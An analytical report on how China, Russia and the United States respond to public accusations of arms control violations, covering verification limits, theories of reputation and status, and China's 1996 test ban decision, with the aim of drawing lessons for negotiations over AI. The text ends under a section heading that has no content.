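# How China, Russia and the United States Respond to Public Accusation in Arms Control, and What This Means for AI Negotiations

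## How states are accused of breaking arms control rules, and how they can answer

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit, ban or give notice of particular weapons and military activities. No court or police force enforces most of them, so a government that believes a rival has broken its promise must decide for itself how to respond. It can let the matter go, complain in confidence, impose sanctions, build up its own forces or accuse the rival in public. On 6 February 2026, for example, the US under secretary of state for arms control, DiNanno, publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

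The accusation came more than five years after the event. Going public may rally allies, prepare the ground for a military response or shame the rival into stopping. It may also reveal how the accuser found out, disrupt private talks that were making progress, or fail because the evidence convinces nobody. The outcome depends a good deal on how much the accused state cares what others think of it, and China, Russia and the United States may not care equally. This also matters for negotiations over artificial intelligence, where states have few agreed ways to check on one another and may have to rely partly on fear of exposure in place of the inspectors used under older treaties.

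### From an event to an accusation

An accusation takes four steps: somebody detects an event, ties it to a state, publishes the charge and persuades an audience.

National intelligence services do most of the detection, using satellites, sensors, intercepts and informants. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Strategic Arms Control* (Dunn, Baklitskiy and Zhao, 2021), Dunn recalls that the first US–Soviet agreements relied on these national means alone. Those agreements therefore covered only what each side could check from a distance. On-site inspection began in the mid-1980s. Treaty bodies also run their own instruments, and independent scientists study seismic records and commercial satellite images. In 2021, American researchers used a private company's images to find China's new missile silo fields.

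Small or hidden events can escape all of them. The network that monitors the nuclear test ban can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, according to the head of the monitoring body in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). A tester can also muffle the shock by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling reduces the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in rock. A 400-tonne explosion in rock would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Seismologists can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tonnes near old test sites, where they have records of earlier explosions to compare. The detection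 threshold can also change. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

When the event is an underground explosion, its location usually shows which state was responsible, and the harder task is establishing what happened. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR studied the June 2020 signal and found a wave pattern that fits an explosion, but an earthquake recorded by only one good station can produce the same pattern. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge, Liang reports. Official bodies can also disagree openly about what happened. After two tremors in North Korea in September 2017, China's earthquake agency suspected an explosion while the test ban body thought a man-made cause unlikely, as The Jerusalem Post's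 *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* records. After a computer intrusion or a poisoning, the harm is usually not in doubt and the argument is over who did it. In the cyber cases, private security companies often hold the best evidence.

The accuser must also show that the act broke a rule. In 2019 the State Department judged that China had "probably carried out" weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not call this a violation. The test ban covers any nuclear explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and a distant seismometer cannot show whether a small test produced one.

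Governments normally decide whether to publish a charge, and the decision is political. Treaty bodies mostly supply data and leave the judgement to their members. In a public attribution, a government says publicly that a named state is responsible for a particular act. In shaming, it also condemns the state in order to lower its standing with others and so change its conduct. Governments make public only part of what they know, and sometimes only after others have disclosed it. China tested a weapon in orbit in late October 2026, but the test became public only in December, when four unnamed sources described it to Reuters (*China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). A Pentagon official then confirmed that the department knew about it. Nobody in the story claimed that the test broke a treaty. Rupp's *Striking the Right Balance* advises accusers to explain why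 the act matters and substantiate the charge, while weighing what to withhold. The paper is about cyber operations, but its advice also applies to arms control. Too little evidence can make a charge hard to believe, but too much can show the accused how to hide better.

Whether an accusation persuades depends on the audience. An ally may accept a secret briefing, but a non-aligned government will probably want evidence it can check, and the public of the accused state may hear only its own government's version of the charge. Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed his claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). Even a persuaded audience may do nothing. DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that the political and military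 consequences matter most after detection, since only they decide whether the violator gains in the end.

### The agreements in question

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, but nine of the 44 have not. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs most of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. It cannot use its further tools for disputed claims and small explosions, including on-site inspections, until the treaty enters into force, as Floyd (2026) pointed out when reporters pressed him about June 2020.

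The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The OPCW, the convention's organisation in The Hague, inspects declared sites. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any other site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each hold a veto. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In the paper with Dunn and Baklitskiy, Zhao notes that, from China's perspective, the United States was dropping its usual insistence on verification.

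The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for data exchanges and inspections. It did not cover Chinese or short-range weapons. It expired on 5 February 2026, the day before DiNanno spoke. The president of the UN General Assembly has said that strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

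The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) of 1987 is a political arrangement, not a treaty. Its 35 member governments follow common guidelines that restrict exports of missiles and of the parts and technology for them, especially missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. China has never joined, but it has promised at various times to observe the guidelines, so in this field it can be accused of breaking a political promise.

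The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can stop a text. The Conference on Disarmament works under the same rule. Test ban negotiations ended there in August 1996 without unanimity, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear war. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. A consensus rule protects a state that wants to block a text, but the other states in the room can see it doing so.

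### What an accused state stands to lose

Others judge both whether a state keeps its agreements (its reputation for compliance) and whether it will stand firm under pressure (its reputation for resolve). A true accusation can bring these two reputations into conflict. If the accused state admits the breach and stops, it may look like a better treaty partner, but it has also shown future accusers that pressure works.

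Status is a state's accepted rank among others, for instance as a responsible major power. In Dunn and colleagues, Zhao writes that most states accept that public support for arms control improves their image, and that great powers use arms control diplomacy to win backing for their wider foreign policy. Yet he finds that China had not decided whether it wanted formal recognition as a peer of the United States. It enjoyed the prestige of a first-class military power but worried that the attention would spoil its image as a peacefully rising one. An accuser who appeals to China's standing as a great power is therefore invoking a status about which Chinese officials have mixed feelings.

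All of these depend on the audience, meaning whoever's opinion the accused state may care about: its own public, its allies, non-aligned states or the accuser. A government may not care what the United States thinks but still care what Indonesia or Brazil thinks. Material losses, which are separate from reputation, are losses of trade, technology, money or security. Suppose a state stops selling missiles after an accuser has both condemned the sales and barred the seller's firms from buying American electronics. Reputational leverage is only the part of that change caused by concern for others' opinion, beyond what losing the electronics would have caused by itself.

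### The possible answers

The easiest answer is to deny the charge or to stay silent, which commits the accused state to even less. A counter-accusation, which charges the accuser with the same or worse conduct, shifts the argument away from the original charge. A government can also admit that a missile or activity exists but deny that it breaks the rules, by arguing that the missile flies less far than the accuser claims or that the treaty permits the activity. It may also offer a visit or call for an inquiry, which can be a sincere attempt to settle the dispute or a way to gain time, depending on what the visitors are allowed to see.

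Other answers change what the state does. It may continue the activity and hide it better. It may retaliate with sanctions, expulsions or weapons of its own. Accusation sometimes makes a state or its public more defiant, which is known as backlash. The state may comply quietly, ending the activity while still denying that it took place, or it may openly admit the breach and correct it. It may also leave the agreement, although the accuser may leave first. DiNanno gave Russian violations as the reason the United States had withdrawn from the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory.

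Governments combine these answers, and their statements are a poor guide to their actions. A state may deny everything and still close the accused plant within days. An accuser who wants the conduct to end has then succeeded, though it will look like a failure in the press.

### Why sensitivity to opinion is hard to measure

A government's motives are hard to observe. One that gives way to criticism will rarely admit it, and will prefer to say that it acted on principle or had planned the change all along. Guilty and innocent states both issue denials, so an observer can learn almost nothing from a denial. Concealment is just as ambiguous. DiNanno claimed that the Chinese military muffled its tests because it knew that they broke test ban commitments. If that is right, somebody in Beijing worried about being caught, but they may have feared disgrace, or only that the United States would resume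 testing too. And when fear of exposure stops a government from committing a violation, researchers have no event to study.

Accusers also choose which cases to make public, and this can bias the record. Rupp observes that states typically direct public attributions at adversaries. The record therefore contains few accusations between friendly states, where reputation might matter more. Governments have also often tried private channels before going public. If those channels worked on the states that care most about their reputation, the public cases involve the states that are harder to influence, and shaming will look less effective than it is. It can also look more effective than it is, if accusers publicly charge only the states they expect to yield.

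A private protest, made to a government in confidence, becomes public only if someone discloses it. In September 2026, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* about confidential talks with China on the testing charge, held on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), which relays the report, says the United States was proposing seismic and radiation sensors. *中美据报私下探讨核武问题 消息指双方下月继续跟进*, from Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, adds that all five recognised nuclear powers might adopt any new checks, which would avoid singling out Beijing. Leaks of this kind are unreliable in the details. CNN reported in October that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials flatly denied it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If China did accept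 sensors, the public charge, the private talks and the American threat to resume testing could each be credited.

That last point is the general problem with material costs. Sanctions usually arrive with the condemnation or shortly after it, so when a state then changes its conduct, it is hard to tell which of the two caused the change. The most useful episodes are those in which a state is condemned but not sanctioned, or in which sanctions end while the criticism continues.

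No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these problems. Theory can predict which states should care, whose opinion they should care about, and what we should then observe, but it cannot show that they do care. Case histories show the order of events and occasionally, once archives open, what the decision-makers said. They cannot show what would have happened if the accuser had kept quiet, and the archives on recent Chinese and Russian decisions are mostly closed. Measurements taken before and after an accusation, such as counts of intrusions by the same hackers, do track behaviour, though a lower count may only mean that the hackers have become harder to detect. Statistical studies compare many cases and can adjust for some of the differences between them, but an average over a hundred or more countries may be a poor guide to three great powers. The negotiating record shows which texts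 states will endorse and which they block, but not whether they acted out of embarrassment or interest.

Survey experiments come closest to isolating the effect of an accusation. Researchers randomly choose which participants read an accusation, with no sanction attached, so a difference in answers between the two groups must come from the accusation. But the participants are members of the public, and it is uncertain, especially in China and Russia, how much their opinions influence the officials who would have to stop the tests.

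## What theories of reputation and status predict

Most states keep most of their treaties, including obligations that have become inconvenient and that no court could enforce. Scholars who treat states as self-interested say they do so because a breach would harm them later. These scholars disagree about how much of that harm would come from a damaged reputation, and so about how much a public accusation can achieve.

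### Why a selfish state might keep its word

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) is based on three consequences of breaking an agreement, which the political scientist Thompson summarizes in a review. Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop cooperating in return, retaliation is the fear that they will punish the violator, and reputation is the need to look trustworthy to find partners later. If Russia builds a banned missile, the United States may build one of its own, impose sanctions, or offer less for Russia's next promise. The first two responses would harm Russia materially, and only the third would come from its loss of reputation.

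Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains how the third cost works. Other states give more in exchange for a promise they believe, so a state with a good reputation can get more money or concessions at the next negotiation. He treats a state's reputation as other states' estimate of how much it will give up to keep its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to accept a larger loss in order to comply than a state with a bad one. They also know roughly what each state would gain by cheating, so they can predict whether it will comply, and they change their estimate only when that prediction is wrong. Its reputation falls if it cheats when they expected it to comply, and rises if it complies when they expected it to cheat.

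It follows that a state gains no credit for promises that are easy to keep. Iceland and Lesotho, for example, would not improve their reputations by signing a treaty not to invade each other. Nor does a breach that everyone expected damage a state's reputation, as when a country in civil war fails to carry out an environmental treaty. If most governments already assume that Russia will break an arms control treaty whenever it benefits from doing so, proof of another breach should do Russia little harm. The same accusation could do more harm to a state with a better record.

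Guzman describes reputation as a marginal influence on whether states comply with international law. It can tip a close decision, but stronger incentives will outweigh it. He concedes that such incentives outweigh international law more often in national security than in trade. A state's concern for its reputation for resolve may also discourage compliance.

The reputational penalty is attractive to the accuser because nobody has to organise it. Other governments lower their opinion of the violator on their own, but only if they accept that a breach took place. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that formal dispute settlement increases the damage to a violator's reputation, because a recognised body rules on the breach and publicises the ruling. Arms control accusations rarely end in such a ruling, and the accusation about June 2020 has not.

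### One state, several reputations

Downs and Jones (2002) point out in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that states cheat more often, and vary more in reliability from treaty to treaty, than they would if every breach damaged every relationship. The burden of keeping a promise changes over time, and it changes differently from one treaty to another. A recession may make a trade agreement painful without affecting a pesticide agreement. Other governments therefore have reason to revise their opinion of a violator only for agreements that are exposed to similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

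The United States, for instance, had one reputation among UN officials, to whom it owed dues, and a different one among NATO officials, whose bills it had paid. Each group knew about the other's experience but gave it little weight in its own plans. After a few Haitian security men turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany needed reassuring, since no German official would have thought that the United States valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

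They do think that breaches of trade and security agreements have wider consequences than breaches of environmental or human rights agreements, because a major security shock affects other dealings too. States also get fewer chances to prove themselves in a defensive alliance than under a trade treaty, so they take longer to build a separate reputation there. An arms control violation should therefore do more harm to a state's reputation in other areas than most violations do. But India need not doubt Russia's word on arms deliveries after Russia broke a missile treaty with the United States, if it thinks Moscow has different reasons to keep the two promises. Other states may likewise learn little about a government's promise on AI from its cheating on missiles, unless they believe the same pressures would tempt it to break both.

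Some apparent losses of reputation are really punishments. Other states imposed sanctions on Iraq after it violated its weapons inspection agreement, but not because they expected it to default on its trade treaties. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty and suggest how to recognise one. A government that has lost trust in a violator will reduce cooperation where it is most vulnerable to another breach, while one that wants to coerce the violator will reduce cooperation where this does the violator the most damage. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but made no such threat over environmental or arms agreements. By this test the WTO threat was a linkage penalty, and any change it produced in China would count as the effect of a material cost.

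Guzman accepts that states may have several reputations but denies that this makes reputation weak. If only trade conduct affects a country's reputation in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more than it would if many other kinds of conduct also counted. Separate reputations therefore strengthen the incentive to comply in fields where a state wants more agreements and weaken it elsewhere. The argument is sound, but it also means that a government has little reason to protect its reputation in nuclear arms control if it expects or wants no further treaties in that field.

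### Passing governments and indispensable partners

Guzman models the state as a single, very long-lived person. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that the government in office decides whether to comply, while its successors bear much of the reputational damage from a violation. A US president may care more about the country's reputation abroad in the first year of a term than when seeking re-election. An authoritarian ruler who feels secure may take a long view, while one who fears an uprising may care only about the next few months.

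The penalty also depends on whom or what foreigners blame. Brewster uses the American treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay after 2001 as an example. Foreign governments might have blamed the Bush administration, in which case a new president with different views could repair the damage quickly. They might instead have concluded that American voters would support such policies, which would take several elections to disprove. Or they might have blamed the discretion the constitution gives any president in wartime, which no single government could correct. In that last case the reputation belongs to the state, so it gives the government little incentive to behave well.

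This argument has mixed implications for all three powers. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have each ruled for more than a decade, so they cannot blame an old violation on a predecessor, and they may expect to live with the consequences of a new one. An American president can disown a predecessor's actions, but foreign governments may also infer that an American promise will last only until the next election, and no president can do much to change that inference.

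Brewster's other objection is more serious for great powers. In Guzman's theory, a bad reputation hurts because others exclude the violator from later agreements or demand more from it before letting it join. Exclusion works for a trade deal, but when an agreement needs wide participation to achieve anything, it harms those who do the excluding. Brewster gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as one example. The same problem would arise with a strategic arms treaty without Russia, or an AI agreement without China or the United States. Each of the three can expect the others to negotiate with it again however badly it has behaved. For example, Washington accused China of a secret test and then held confidential talks with it about monitoring.

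Brewster also objects that the theory is too easy to confirm. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of trade rules, one could argue from Guzman's book either that the United States had damaged its reputation in every field for years, or that it had done so only in politically sensitive industries like steel and textiles. The theory can also explain any compliance as the effect of reputation and any cheating as a case where other interests outweighed it. To be useful, it would have to predict which accusations should hurt which governments.

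### Seeking status, by several routes

Theories of status help explain what a government wants others to admire. In *Status Seekers*, Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko (2010) argue that since the end of the Cold War, China and Russia have both set out to restore their status as great powers. China's status had suffered badly after the repression around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Russia's with the breakup of the Soviet Union. Their argument relies on social identity theory, a theory from psychology that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinctive and well regarded.

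A group that feels undervalued can improve its position in three ways. It can emulate the leading group and try to join it, as Russia did when Catherine the Great tried to westernise it. It can compete with the leader on the leader's own ground, as in an arms race. It can also be creative, which means finding some other quality in which it excels and persuading others to value that. A government does this when it presents itself as the champion of developing countries, or as the only nuclear power with a sincere policy of restraint.

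The three strategies imply different responses to criticism. An emulator wants admission to the club, so it should often give way when club members accuse it of breaking the rules. A competitor has good reason to defy such accusations, since backing down before its rival would lower its standing. A creative state should care mainly about accusations that challenge the quality it claims for itself, and about the opinion of the audience to which it makes that claim. It might ignore an American complaint about missile numbers but react strongly if African or Southeast Asian governments called it a nuclear bully.

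If China has lately preferred creativity and Russia competition, an accuser should expect more face-saving from China and more defiance from Russia. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) starts from a similar observation, that Russia has sought status more aggressively and confrontationally than China. It argues that this is because China has been rising and Russia declining, and a country's trajectory affects the risks it will take for status. A rising power can reasonably expect more recognition later if it avoids trouble now, whereas a declining one may see little point in waiting.

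Neither China nor Russia has stuck to one strategy, which is a problem for all such contrasts. Larson and Shevchenko themselves, in *Quest for Status*, find emulation, competition and creativity at various times in the history of both. Russia's government sought a place among the Western powers in the early 1990s and went to war in Ukraine in defiance of them two decades later. China denounced the nuclear non-proliferation system as unfair in the 1960s, joined the treaty in 1992 and signed the test ban in 1996. So the theory at most predicts how a government will react while it follows a particular strategy, not that China is by nature sensitive to opinion and Russia immune to it. An analyst has to identify the strategy first, from evidence other than the reaction. Labelling Russia a competitor because it defied an accusation, and then explaining the defiance by its competitive strategy,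 is the circular reasoning that Brewster describes.

This work's practical advice is more reliable than its labels. According to the Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief drawn from the 2010 article, China and Russia are more likely to contribute to global governance when they believe it will raise their prestige, and they will only really cooperate if they are not made to adopt Western democratic reforms. Larson and Shevchenko also describe both states there as outsiders to the liberal core of states, whose rules they sometimes reject. An accusation made in the name of that core therefore threatens a membership they may not want, while credit for leading on a problem offers them prestige. Alastair Iain Johnston's work on social influence in Chinese diplomacy likewise stresses the wish for approval. The source of criticism probably matters too, and Rochelle Terman has studied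 how criticism works differently between rivals and between allies.

### How exposure can weaken a rule

Public accusations also affect governments other than the accused. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations can damage the rule itself. A government that thought nearly everybody complied learns that cheating is more common, and concludes that its own breach would bring less disgrace than it had feared. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism and expect it to matter most while a rule is new. Publicity also makes the threat clearer to neighbours, who may tolerate a suspected secret weapons programme but want weapons of their own once they know it exists.

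Their formal model has an enforcer, a possible violator and a third state that learns of a violation only if the enforcer reveals it. If exposure would make the violator stop, the enforcer should expose it, since the third state then has no threat to answer and sees the rule upheld. The enforcer should also go public if the third state would comply regardless. It does better to keep quiet only when the violator would not stop and the third state would follow its example. This assumes that the enforcer prefers one violator to two.

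To test the model, they examined how the United States handled 13 cases in which other states secretly pursued nuclear weapons after the norm against proliferation emerged in the late 1960s. Iraq counts twice, before and after 1990. They used declassified documents to judge whether American officials expected the state to yield and how likely the officials thought other states were to follow. The model predicted that the United States would conceal what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq. The United States did so in all five cases and in none of the other eight.

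Israel is the best-documented case. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon and that no pressure would make it give the weapon up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and that distant states would refuse to join the NPT. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. The *New York Times* reported the story from a leak the following year, but American officials still declined to confirm it, hoping that some doubt would restrain Israel's neighbours.

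Brazil was equally unlikely to yield, but its main rival, Argentina, was talking to it and seemed unlikely to build a bomb in response. The United States therefore disclosed what it knew. US officials did expect South Korea to yield. They threatened to cut military aid worth 225 million dollars a year and made loans for its nuclear industry conditional on ratifying the NPT. South Korea suspended its talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and its formal weapons programme that December.

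These cases support a narrower claim than the theory makes. They are evidence of what American officials feared and how they acted on it, but not of whether exposure would have set off a chain of proliferation. Carnegie and Carson also count any sharing of intelligence with other governments as publicity. In South Korea this meant quiet talks with nuclear suppliers and authorised leaks, so the case provides little evidence about open condemnation. The pressure there was also largely material. Washington may sometimes have stayed silent to protect its allies. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and pre-1990 Iraq were not American allies, though they accept that other motives would have been enough to explain the silence over Pakistan.

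None of the states studied was a great power, because the Chinese and Soviet programmes predated the norm. Among great powers, it is also harder to separate the state enforcing the norm from the state that might copy a violation. The enforcer in the model wants to stop a third state from copying the violation, but when Washington accuses China of testing, the United States is itself the state most likely to follow. A government that wants the freedom to match a breach has good reason to publicise it, even when it cannot reverse the breach.

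Silence about violations can also do harm, because states that know the enforcer sometimes hides them may suspect cheating where there is none and arm against it. After the 1991 Gulf War, other countries discovered how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced and that the United States had kept quiet about it in the 1980s. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fear of such concealment may have helped persuade governments to give the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers. An international inspectorate is less free than a single state to keep violations secret, so it will also expose some that nobody can reverse.

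### A worked example

A simple inequality makes it easier to see how these arguments fit together. It is an illustration only. None of the authors above proposed it, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose that a state violates an agreement if

B > d × q × (R + S − G)

Here B is what the state gains from the violation, d is the chance that someone detects it, and q is the chance that others then believe the charge. R is the damage to the state's reputation, and S is the material harm, including sanctions and any weapons that rivals build in response. G is the domestic gain from defying an accuser, which is subtracted because it reduces the harm of being accused. The right-hand side is the harm the government should expect when it decides whether to cheat.

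Suppose an agreement has weak verification and no sanctions. A violation has a 50% chance of being detected, others believe the accusation 60% of the time, and the violator then suffers a reputational loss of 8. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 = 2.4, which deters a minor violation worth 2 but not a major one worth 10. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Case | d | q | R | S | G | Expected cost | Deters B = 2? | Deters B = 10? |
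|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone, weak verification | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | Yes | No |
| The same, with a gain from defiance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | No | No |
| Sanctions added, weak verification | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| Reputation alone, strong verification | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | Yes | No |
| Sanctions and strong verification | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 16.2 | Yes | Yes |

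A modest reward for defiance is enough to make even the minor violation worthwhile. Better verification raises the deterrent value of the same reputation from 2.4 to about 6.5, which would stop many medium-sized violations. Reputation alone could never stop the major violation, which is worth 10, because even certain detection and universal belief would raise its deterrent value only to 8. In the last row, reputation supplies about 6.5 of the expected cost of 16.2, and sanctions supply the other 9.7. Sanctions alone would just fail to deter the major violation, so Guzman's point about the margin still holds: reputation can tip a decision that sanctions have already made close.

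The inequality treats R as a fixed number, which most of the scholars discussed above would dispute. For Guzman, R depends on what others already expected of the state; for Downs and Jones, on the subject and the partner; and for Brewster, on how long the government expects to last. Both q and R also vary by audience. In addition, q should not multiply every term, because sanctions can follow a charge that much of the world doubts, and a leader can benefit from defiance precisely because the public at home thinks the charge is false.

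The accused state can also influence these numbers. Morse and Pratt (2019) studied how Sweden and Israel answered accusations that they had broken the rules against torture. In their account, a government first denies the act or calls it an accident, and then plays down its seriousness or renews its commitment to the rules. The first kind of answer lowers q, and the second lowers R. The formula omits Carnegie and Carson's concern that exposing one state's breach may change what other states expect to gain or lose by cheating.

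It also describes a government that has not yet cheated. Exposure changes the choice because the government has already lost some of its reputation, and stopping will restore it only if others are willing to forgive. If the government also expects others to see a retreat as weakness, it may deny everything and carry on, even though a credible risk of exposure might have kept it from starting.

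## Case histories: China

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, although its weapons scientists wanted more tests. According to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), this was the first time China had joined other states in accepting a verifiable limit on its own weapons. If concern for its image has ever changed what China does with its nuclear arsenal, this is the most likely case.

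The fullest argument that it did comes from Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard. In *Social States* (2007), he studied Chinese diplomats in security institutions between 1980 and 2000 to explain why they sometimes cooperated when this did nothing for China's material power. He describes three processes. In mimicry, a newcomer copies others because it does not yet know the rules. Under social influence, which accusers mostly rely on, a state changes its behaviour to win praise or avoid condemnation, but its beliefs stay the same. Persuasion changes the beliefs themselves. A persuaded government keeps its promise even when nobody is watching, while one under social influence keeps it only if others can see whether it does.

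After China joined the disarmament conference in Geneva around 1980, its foreign ministry began with mimicry, copying the working papers and technical arguments of other delegations, and built up its own group of arms control experts. Ambrosetti (2010), in a review also titled *Social States*, writes that these experts took the lead in coordinating policy between ministries because the talks were growing more complex, and that they competed with the army and the nuclear weapons industry. By the 1990s China therefore had officials who heard other delegations' opinions every day and had some influence at home.

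Johnston relies heavily on more than 120 interviews. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that the interviews date from 1996 to 2001 and are all anonymous, and that Johnston admits that Chinese secrecy makes this research difficult. Diplomats may also exaggerate the importance of image, since it was their main argument for signing.

### The decision to stop testing

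When talks on the treaty opened in January 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia had stopped testing and France had paused. China kept testing once or twice a year, as Johnson (2013) notes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*. Gill and Medeiros count six Chinese tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice the country's usual rate. Some took place outside the normal testing season, which suggests the scientists were hurrying to finish before a ban.

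France resumed testing in September 1995 and was also criticised, but after its last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. China had opposed a UN General Assembly resolution in December 1995 that urged an end to testing. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and its parliament passed a protest resolution that August. Demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and the three governments formally protested about the test site at Lop Nur. President Jiang Zemin replied that China understood their worries about the environment but that there was no evidence of harm.

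China's armed forces and weapons laboratories argued that the country was not technically ready to sign. The foreign ministry answered that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would bring practical gains such as a calmer international environment for economic growth and further American and Russian disarmament. Gill and Medeiros conclude, partly from interviews in Beijing, that the ministry persuaded the leadership. They add that the leaders seem to have justified the decision on grounds of national interest rather than a new belief in cooperative security.

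China then abandoned positions it had defended for much of the negotiation. It dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and stopped linking the treaty to a promise by all nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first. It also compromised on the rules for on-site inspections. When it announced its moratorium after a last test in July 1996, it said this was partly a response to the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons. Addressing those states fits Larson and Shevchenko's idea of a creative strategy.

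Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, shows that the concession was a real military sacrifice. By her count, China had carried out only 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia. Without more tests, China would struggle to develop warheads light enough to put several on one missile, and would find it harder to be sure its existing weapons still worked.

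The decision surprised Johnston. Using evidence up to the autumn of 1995, he had predicted that China would cooperate just enough to improve its image, but would not commit itself in 1996 if this limited the development of its arsenal. A well-informed specialist had wrongly assumed that China would act on narrow self-interest. But this also means he applied the theory of social influence to the case after he knew the outcome.

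China may have accepted the test ban for other reasons, such as having already learned most of what it needed from testing. In 1999 a US congressional committee alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs. The Chinese government replied that its own scientists had mastered the neutron bomb and learned to miniaturise warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. Either stolen designs or China's own progress would have made the ban easier to accept, but both governments had political reasons for their claims.

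Gallagher gives more weight to strategy. In her account, Chinese officials saw the superpowers cutting their arsenals and moving closer to China's view that nuclear weapons should only deter nuclear attack. They also hoped the treaty would restrain India. She agrees that China wanted to look responsible to developing countries, but thinks it mattered most that officials no longer believed they needed more tests to deter an attack.

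Financial pressure from Japan had less influence on China's decision to stop nuclear testing and sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Some analysts thought that China had cancelled a test in autumn 1995 to protect its Japanese aid, but it tested twice in 1996 while Japan's grants remained suspended. After the July test, Japan considered withholding its much larger soft loans but decided not to. Talks on a loan package worth about 5.3 billion dollars began once China had signed the treaty, so the prospect of those loans may have helped persuade it to sign.

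Ambrosetti doubts that anyone can separate reputation from material power in this way. Officials with a good reputation abroad can use it to obtain resources, and a group's disapproval may partly reflect the power of its strongest members. This objection is fair for Japan and the United States, but it applies less to the non-nuclear states that China mentioned in its July announcement, because most of them could do little to reward or punish China.

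International opinion probably had its greatest effect on the timing of China's decision to stop testing. The weapons scientists wanted to continue, and the diplomatic damage from being the only country still testing helped persuade the leaders to overrule them. Little evidence suggests that China would have given up tests its leaders considered essential to deterrence. Guzman describes a similar marginal influence.

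India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, giving China reasons to reconsider its support for the treaty and its own testing moratorium. China nevertheless continued to declare its support for both, and promised to ratify the treaty as soon as the United States did.

### Landmines and defence papers

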